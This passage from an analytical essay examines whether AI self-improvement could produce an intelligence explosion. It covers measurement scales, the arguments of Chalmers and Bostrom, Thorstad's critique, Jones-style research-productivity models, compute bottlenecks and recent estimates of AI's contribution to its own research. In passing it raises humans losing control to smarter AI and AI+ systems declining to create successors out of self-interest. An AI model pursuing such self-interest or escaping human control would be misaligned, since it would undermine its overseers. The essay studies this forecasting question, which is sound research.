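The number of tasks per failure becomes infinite at t = 1, but only because the system stops making mistakes on these tasks. Its success rate rises at a constant pace up to that point.

Physicists call an infinity that arises only from the way numbers are assigned to places a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing can cross outwards, but physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of his coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes.

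In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) works through a similar case in chess. He gives a perfect player an intelligence of 1 and supposes that the best program available at time t has an intelligence of t. Converting each intelligence I to 1/(1 − I) makes the best program's intelligence infinite at t = 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because the best program at time t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than the best one at time t.

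We can't tell which scale is right from mathematics alone, because the formula 1 − 1/A turns any score A that grows without limit into one that stays below 1. In the reliability case, we know the infinity is an artefact because a system that never fails at the tasks can't get any better at them. If there were always harder problems to solve, the bounded scale would only hide real growth.

Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense. For the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), the logarithm to base 10 is 1, 2 and 3 at t = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but it still grows without limit as t approaches 1. A rising percentage growth rate may not remain after a change of scale. A double exponential has one, but its logarithm is a plain exponential, whose percentage growth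 rate is constant, and the logarithm of that is a straight line, whose percentage growth rate falls.

Whether intelligence grows at an accelerating rate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Switching to a logarithmic scale can remove the accelerating growth that defines an intelligence explosion, though it would not remove a finite-time singularity, which hardly anyone expects. Claims about dates avoid this problem, because the date on which an AI system first proves a certain theorem is the same on every scale. Generation times also avoid it, since people measure them in months or days.

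### What time horizons and capability indices measure

METR's time horizon has a true zero because it is a length of time. A two-hour horizon is therefore twice a one-hour horizon, but the system that has it may not be twice as able. Ord compares the measure to the average time between failures. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. With a horizon of one hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks. As its horizon doubles to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises by less each time, to 71, 84, 92 and 96 per cent.

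An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, which are mostly routine professional work at a computer. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

METR's estimates have risen from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. Sixteen hours is the most METR can measure with its current tasks.

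The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical model in which each AI system has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, at 167. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as with Elo ratings, this doesn't mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

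Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is close to a straight line. Over much of the same period, METR's horizons doubled every few months. Both organisations were measuring largely the same generation of AI systems, so whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale used. A sudden break in either trend would be more informative, because a smooth change of scale can't produce one.

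### More speed, or more intelligence?

Faster computers are the most familiar route to an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks what would explode. He imagines a society of software minds, perhaps scans of human brains, living in a virtual world on computers whose power keeps growing. The effect of the extra power depends on how the society uses it.

If the power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Suppose their speed at outside time t is 1/(1 − t). They live through 2.3 units of time by t = 0.9, 4.6 by t = 0.99 and 6.9 by t = 0.999, and the total grows without limit as t approaches 1. They could therefore live through an endless future within one unit of outside time without necessarily becoming more intelligent.

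Outside observers could record events and replay them slowly, falling further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter concludes that perhaps neither group would perceive an intelligence explosion, and asks in what sense one would then have happened.

His argument is convincing for speed but weaker for intelligence. If the inhabitants became more intelligent as well as faster, they could detect the change by returning to problems they had once failed to solve. Outsiders could check a proof or test a machine that the inhabitants sent out, even without understanding how the inhabitants had arrived at it. The thought experiment shows that a speed explosion can occur without an intelligence explosion, but not that an intelligence explosion would be undetectable.

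Speed and intelligence are also harder to separate when only some things accelerate. If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though they have to wait for new information. If only the surroundings speed up, the minds get more information for each decision but less time to consider it. A chess program on a faster computer searches more moves before its clock runs out, so it plays better with the same method.

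In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter report the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog would never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thought. They reply that an AI system might use more powerful mental representations than people do, which would make its thinking better as well as faster. They also think the possibility of emulating a human brain on a computer weakens the objection, presumably because a sped-up human mind would start with human abilities. They answer a different objection, that intelligence may have a limit, with Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI system might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Speed can make up for a lack of intelligence only on problems that a mind would eventually solve, so Walsh's objection matters less for a machine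 that already does research as well as a person.

The society could also use its extra computing power to run more minds. Hutter expects a larger society to make more inventions per year, but doubts that this always makes it more intelligent as a whole. An ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant, but it isn't obvious that groups keep getting cleverer as they grow.

Copying a mind would be as easy as copying software, and Hutter thinks this would lower the value of life well before any singularity. In his view, society values life partly because a life is expensive to produce and replace. Someone with a backup from yesterday could play a dangerous game and lose at most a day. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him can do the same research almost for free. He suggests it may become ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or kill such minds at will if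 they are abundant or have backups.

The prediction about people's attitudes is plausible, but the ethical suggestion also assumes that the worth of a life depends on how hard it is to replace. Printing made books cheap without making them less worth reading. A mind that wants to go on living might also take little comfort in having a copy.

### Stating the growth claim without intelligence

Some philosophers doubt that "general intelligence" is a coherent concept, or that it applies to machines. Thorstad (2024), who criticizes the growth claim in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants the concept for the sake of argument but asks what it could mean to say that AI systems' intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. The figure makes sense for computer hardware, which has traditionally doubled in performance every two years, or 25 times in fifty years. If intelligence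 had grown as much, people would have remained in charge throughout the rise, and there would be little reason to expect another thousandfold rise to transform history.

The objection works against any claim that a machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, because such a claim requires a scale with a true zero. Thorstad also quotes David Chalmers, who discusses a machine that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison does not require a true zero, because it only compares two gaps.

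The growth claim needs numbers, but they don't have to measure intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The question doesn't mention how intelligent the systems are. The median participant didn't expect such an acceleration but gave it substantial probability, and the answers have barely changed since 2016.

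Another option is to measure control. Everitt and colleagues argue that if two agents have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the one with a much higher Legg-Hutter score will typically get its way. But resources also affect who wins. A weak chess player with an extra queen can beat a strong one, so winning is an imperfect guide to intelligence.

Economists who model RSI often let A stand for computing efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can run. Ord thinks this is a clever way to avoid measuring intelligence, but he points out that it models an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. Research might speed up enormously because there were more AI researchers, even if none of them were cleverer. Even unlimited computing power might not produce ability in every field, because much recent progress relies on training with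 answers that a computer can check, and many fields have no such answers. The restated growth claim therefore supports the height claim less than the original did.

Measuring technological progress by counting papers or patents would again require deciding how much weight to give each one. A better measure is how long human researchers would have taken to make the same advances. Progress is ten times faster if ten years' worth of those advances arrive in one. Any such figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe what humans would have done alone, but years have a true zero and a fixed unit. If AI systems deliver two years of human progress in one year, five in the next and twenty in the one after, research is accelerating in a definite sense, whatever intelligence is. How long the pace could keep rising depends on how much more work each new advance requires.

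## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Imagine a line of AI systems in which each one designs the next. If every system is 10 per cent better at designing AI than its own designer, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as good as the people who built the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no system is ever more than about 21 per cent better than those people. Good's argument is compatible with either outcome, and much of the later debate has been about which is more likely.

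### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that opponents would have to say which premise they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
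3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than Good or Vinge did. Each line also includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because then the argument would establish only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

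Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. First, the brain seems to be a machine, and if people can simulate it closely enough, the simulation will behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce intelligence faster. Some philosophers deny that a simulated brain would really think, but Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence only by behaviour.

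The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because improving the process of conception doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Someone who rejects this step has to believe that human intelligence is at or near a limit, or that people can build minds up to their own level and no further. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit.

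The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Chalmers takes the first AI+ that surpasses its creator and calls the size of the improvement δ. If each system can create another that is better by at least δ, and δ is a ratio such as 10 per cent, enough repetitions lead to AI++. Using a fixed ratio excludes sequences like 1, 1½, 1¾, whose gains shrink toward zero, but only by assuming that gains don't shrink this way. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It would be enough for the thesis to hold for one kind of system over perhaps a hundred generations.

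Chalmers thought this thesis was the most promising target for opponents, and was later mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in a journal symposium on his paper focused on it.

Chalmers shows that the argument works for any capacity, not only intelligence, that lets a system create others with proportionately more of it. Programming ability is one example. Framing the thesis this way avoids some of the problems of measuring intelligence. The capacity would then grow explosively, and so would any other ability that increases with it. He leaves open how many abilities would increase this way. He finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, although a superb designer might still be able to create happy systems.

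Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might realize that creating successors is against their interests.

Chalmers offers only thin evidence for the proportionality thesis itself. He suggests that 10 per cent more ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Chalmers regards the difference in their design ability as relatively small.

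Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns would last through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that plenty of people in Turing's day were cleverer than Turing but far worse at designing intelligent machines. Talking about design ability instead of intelligence doesn't help much, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis without much support, though they don't refute it.

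### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), treated the effort that goes into improving a system separately from the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad gives his formula as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance is constant and the system's own effort is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially.

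To get faster growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve by one more unit. Such a system also puts in twice the effort, so it improves four times as fast, and its growth follows the hyperbola with r = 2. Suppose that outside researchers also contribute a constant effort, which equals the system's own at the start and would alone double intelligence every 18 months. Intelligence then first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its initial level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

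Bostrom bases the 1/I assumption on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He says that this, together with better software, roughly doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. If the effort stays constant, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before for the same work, so the work per unit of capacity is inversely proportional to capacity. The arithmetic is correct, but Thorstad rejects both premises. The research effort behind Moore's law rose enormously, and he denies that intelligence doubled whenever hardware did.

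Bostrom also describes specific ways in which improvement might be easy. Engineers might quickly simplify the first simulated brain, or a system might read the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad accepts these as plausible improvements but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. A single mind that had read all of it would still be new, but a system can make that improvement only once. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system's general reasoning might eventually become good enough to take over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion.

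Recalcitrance might also rise. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, keeps Bostrom's formula but supposes that recalcitrance increases linearly with intelligence, as effort does. If effort is I + 1 and recalcitrance is I + 10, the speed of improvement is 0.18 when I is 1, 0.55 when I is 10, 0.92 when I is 100 and 0.99 when I is 1,000. Because effort and recalcitrance rise at the same rate, the speed approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so intelligence grows roughly linearly in the long run.

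Benthall thinks prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence, is likely to behave like this. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Once its calculations are exact, they can't become more accurate, and they can't run faster than the hardware allows. In the statistical model Benthall uses, the starting assumptions are by definition whatever the system didn't learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them. It also can't get better data by thinking, because data have to come from the outside world.

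Benthall concedes that this isn't a decisive argument against an explosion, although he subtitled his paper as a refutation of Bostrom. A limit on accuracy matters little to a system still far below it. He makes a better case that a mind can't improve itself for long by rewriting its own code in isolation, but that case doesn't cover a process in which AI systems also design chips and run experiments.

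### What the history of research shows

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

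His main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures research productivity in many fields by dividing the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it. If this ratio were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep the output growing exponentially.

Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. From 1971 to 2014, the density of transistors grew by a steady 35 per cent a year, but the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so each researcher contributes about a forty-first as much to the growth rate as before. On these figures, the country has to double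 its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied.

One exception is research on cancer treatments, which became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. If so, ideas in a young field like AI might still get easier to find. Bloom and colleagues also mention that firms may do more research simply to defend their market position, which would lower measured productivity even if good ideas were no harder to find.

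How bad the figures look depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. It is hardly surprising if that takes 18 or even 25 times as many researchers. Each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as in the early 1970s.

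This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments against Bostrom. He infers from the eighteenfold increase that hardware's recalcitrance has been rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one more unit, and the eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed for a doubling. Measured per unit of density, recalcitrance fell enormously, almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad can still say that chips aren't minds and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than transistor counts, but his case against Bostrom's model then rests on that claim alone.

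### When each discovery adds researchers

The pond does get harder to fish, whoever is fishing. But the total catch also depends on how many people fish, and when AI systems do the research, each discovery can add more of them. A model that the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, developed in the 1990s makes it possible to weigh the two effects against each other. In a common form, it is

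(dA/dt)/A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the percentage rate at which technology, A, improves, S is the number of researchers, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up progress. Doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ is 1 and rises by about 74 per cent if λ is 0.8. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the rate of progress by 2^β, so the same researchers make progress half as fast if β is 1, and about 71 per cent as fast if β is 0.5.

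With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows whenever β is above zero. If their number grows exponentially, as it did in the chip industry, progress can continue at a steady rate.

Now suppose that AI systems supply all the research labour and that A measures how much labour a given stock of computers can provide, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

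dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, is exponential if they are equal, and slows in percentage terms if λ is smaller. Ideas can therefore get harder to find with every step while progress speeds up, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the rate of progress by 1.74 and the greater difficulty divides it by 1.41, so progress is 23 per cent faster. Each doubling therefore takes about 19 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 1.0 instead, the greater difficulty divides the rate by 2, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent more time than the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

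| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| First four together | 3.0 years | 4 years | 5.0 years |
| All ten together | 4.7 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold increase. Ideas get harder to find at every step in both outer columns, but one column shows an explosion and the other a slowdown.

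If λ is 1, the same equation covers Bostrom's and Benthall's models. Recalcitrance is then proportional to A^(β − 1), so each of their assumptions about it corresponds to a value of β.

| Assumption or measurement | β | Growth if AI supplies all the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | 0 | Infinite at a finite time |
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | Infinite at a finite time |
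| Recalcitrance is constant | 1 | Exponential |
| Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I | 2 | Along a straight line |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | Slower than a straight line |

The measured values of β come from Bloom and colleagues, who divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in output. For chips, this is about 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly, but relative to output growth, the underlying difficulty rose less than in the economy as a whole. Moore's law is Thorstad's main example of ideas getting harder to find, but in Jones's model it is one of the cases most favourable to an explosion.

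Chips wouldn't necessarily set one off, because making them requires factories as well as researchers, and the model counts only researchers. The figures for the whole economy don't show that AI research would fizzle out either, since β varies so much from field to field. For corn, for instance, the estimates are 4.5 and 7.2, depending on how Bloom and colleagues count the research.

Replies to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same general point in 2024. One commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of his paper, wrote that in many coherent models AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty of improving them. The commenter thought the best arguments for an explosion concern the cost of research labour, which might fall fast enough to make the amount of research grow hyperbolically. Machines would then do orders of magnitude more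 intellectual work, even if they aren't orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The commenter considered the extra work almost as important in practice as the extra intelligence would be.

The value of λ for AI systems is also disputed. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. A reader objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time doesn't make its results twice as good, and that running two copies of a system isn't like hiring two researchers, who each bring their own ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel. He imagined copying a talented researcher. The copies would all start with the same ideas and training but could learn new things, whereas a company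 that keeps hiring eventually runs out of equally talented people.

The reader agreed that a few Avas would be nearly as useful as the same number of new colleagues, but expected a firm staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. If so, λ would start close to 1 and fall as the number of copies grew. Growth could then speed up for several doublings before slowing down, even if β stayed constant.

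### Bottlenecks, physical limits and hardware

Jones's model assumes that AI systems can do every part of research, but Thorstad doubts that they could speed up every part. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Making the nine-tenths ten times as fast makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast raises this only to 9.2. In AI research, the part that can't run faster might be mining materials, building factories or generating electricity. Thorstad also points out that computer scientists have worked on basic algorithms for a long time, so some of these algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

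Thorstad's critics have mostly accepted this objection. The commenter who defended the economic argument called bottlenecks an important topic that people often dismiss. But a bottleneck can stop progress from accelerating without making it slow. Thorstad writes both that a single bottleneck would slow self-improvement and that it would halt an intelligence explosion. Both statements can be true, because an explosion in the strict sense ends as soon as the growth rate stops rising. We would have to measure how much bottlenecks limit progress in practice, especially the supply of computing power.

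Thorstad expects any way of improving AI to run into physical and financial obstacles eventually. He says the most advanced transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips can take only so much energy without overheating, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. One reader of the digest disputed his remarks about energy, arguing that energy costs have not risen faster than computing power. Another replied that Sam Altman thinks AI will need a revolution in energy.

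Chalmers had already granted that most feedback loops in nature end because they run out of energy or some other resource. He thought foreseeable supplies would last for many generations of AI+, which would also find new ones. Everyone in this exchange agrees that growth must end somewhere, but the existence of a limit doesn't show whether it lies just above human ability or far beyond it.

Thorstad's remaining technical objection is that intelligence responds weakly to better hardware. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil. In each case, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Hyperbolic growth in intelligence would then require hardware to grow faster than hyperbolically.

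The survey's description of progress in chess and Go as linear depends largely on measuring performance in Elo points. The same progress is exponential in playing strength. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure on which performance improves exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. He could fairly answer that METR's measure also depends on a choice of scale.

The objection does matter if AI research needs better researchers and not just more of them. Suppose that quadrupling A only doubles the useful research labour. S is then proportional to the square root of A, which halves the effect of λ. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the halved value of 0.4 is less than β, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and the explosion in the left-hand column of the earlier table disappears. If twice the computing power runs twice as many researchers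 of the same quality, the square root doesn't apply. Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence diminish, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

Thorstad presents these objections as separate reasons for doubt, but they overlap. Performance on chess or weather prediction may respond weakly to hardware partly because the remaining improvements are difficult. A physical limit is also one kind of bottleneck. Someone who counted each objection as independent evidence would be too confident that growth will slow.

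### How much of the growth claim is left

Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict sustained hyperbolic growth. He considers it an extraordinary claim, which deserves a low probability until someone produces extraordinary evidence for it. The economic commenter replied that world output has grown roughly hyperbolically over the long run, so its continuing to do so wouldn't be extraordinary. But Hanson's three exponential phases fit estimates of past output at least as well, and a pattern that took thousands of years to emerge is weak evidence of what could happen in five. Thorstad's low initial probability seems reasonable for growth over many orders of magnitude, but much less reasonable for a few years of acceleration.

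Readers of the digest disagreed about how long the acceleration would have to last. One asked why an explosion should need more than a few days, arguing that humans lose control of their future as soon as they are no longer the most intelligent agents. Thorstad's side answered that brief acceleration produces something like the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The two positions concern different claims, because a short burst could carry AI past the best humans if it began close to their level, but putting AI as far above people as people are above mice would take a long one.

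Thorstad accepts that diminishing research productivity may not seriously hinder progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His critics mostly defend something of that kind. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also think that evidence from machine learning makes the strong version plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a more cautious assessment of the recent philosophical criticism, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of AI models within a short time, and by enough to matter for safety.

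The arguments support only a conditional claim about growth. If AI systems come to supply most of the labour in AI research, progress will accelerate for as long as λ exceeds β and no bottleneck becomes the main constraint. Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom shows that this would last for the dozens of generations their arguments need, but Thorstad doesn't rule out its lasting for a few doublings. Over so few doublings, the difference between accelerating and slowing growth is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. In the worked cases, the first four doublings take three years if growth is accelerating and five if it is slowing down. The gap becomes enormous only if the same exponents hold for much longer, and we can't infer those exponents for AI from the history of chips, crops and drugs.

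## How strong is AI's contribution to its own improvement so far?

AI systems already help build their successors by writing code, running experiments and preparing training data, and AI companies report that this help is growing quickly. Whether it leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up further research. Economists have begun to estimate this from data on AI progress instead of using exponents estimated for computer chips and crops.

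### What the loop needs to sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training chips. In its model, research raises algorithmic efficiency, so developers need less computation to train a system of a given ability. Higher efficiency makes the next system more able, and a more able system adds to the research effort. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers, which measure how strongly research effort raises efficiency, efficiency raises ability, and ability raises research effort. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

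Public data suggest that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the leading companies' staff and their chips for experiments. Research effort therefore has to triple for the next tripling of efficiency to come as fast as the last (in Jones's model, λ equals β). A tripling of efficiency also adds about seven points to a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so AI's self-improvement sustains itself if those seven points are enough to triple research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15 per cent more research effort for each point.

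The third number is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Nobody had clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that labour is only one part of research. If quadrupling the labour only doubles the research effort, the gain falls to about 4 per cent per point.

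They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the result is sensitive to the inputs. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining. One estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year, and using it with the other figures unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, each discovery takes much more effort than the calculation assumes, and the threshold rises to about 32 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what AI companies spend on AI labour. They conclude that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger,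 and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, considers an explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the report's historical estimates imply that better software is not enough by itself to keep software progress accelerating. Self-sustaining acceleration would therefore require AI systems to do more and better research as the software improves. Eth and Davidson expect a limited supply of chips to slow this acceleration, but they think it might happen anyway.

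The number of chips doesn't have to stay fixed, because better AI earns money to buy more. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek developed a test for several such loops running at once, and Cunningham and colleagues adopt it. In an invented example, 10 per cent better software makes software improve 7 per cent faster and chips accumulate 5 per cent faster, while 10 per cent more chips makes chips accumulate 7 per cent faster and software improve 5 per cent faster. Neither loop can sustain itself alone, because a 10 per cent gain speeds up progress by only 7 per cent. But if software and chips both rise by 10 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 12 per cent, which is more than the gain that caused it, so the percentage growth rates keep rising. In general, this happens when the largest eigenvalue of the table of these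 effects is above 1, and here it is 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues leave such loops out of their own calculation, partly because loops that run through the wider economy are slower.

### Chips and data as bottlenecks

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 per cent to final training runs. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, it would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

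How badly this slows research depends on how easily labour can replace chips. With more time to think, researchers might design smaller experiments or choose them better. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if companies can easily use more of one input when the other becomes expensive. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour multiplies and the number of chips stays fixed, assuming that labour and chips matter equally at the start.

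| Research labour | Elasticity 2 (easy to replace chips) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity ½ (hard to replace chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 1.998 times |

In the right-hand column, no amount of labour can double research effort, while in the left-hand column the supply of chips hardly limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which column is closer to the truth from how the use of researchers and chips varied with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. If they do, experiments get more expensive as AI advances, and labour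 becomes a poorer substitute for chips. Companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could get round the shortage. Such algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them as research advances. They could also shorten training, and with it the generation time.

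Better algorithms may also be of no use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (about 1.5 times). They illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which a system's ability equals its training computation multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or the computation again, whichever is smaller. If computation stays at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes ability ten times as high, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until there are more chips.

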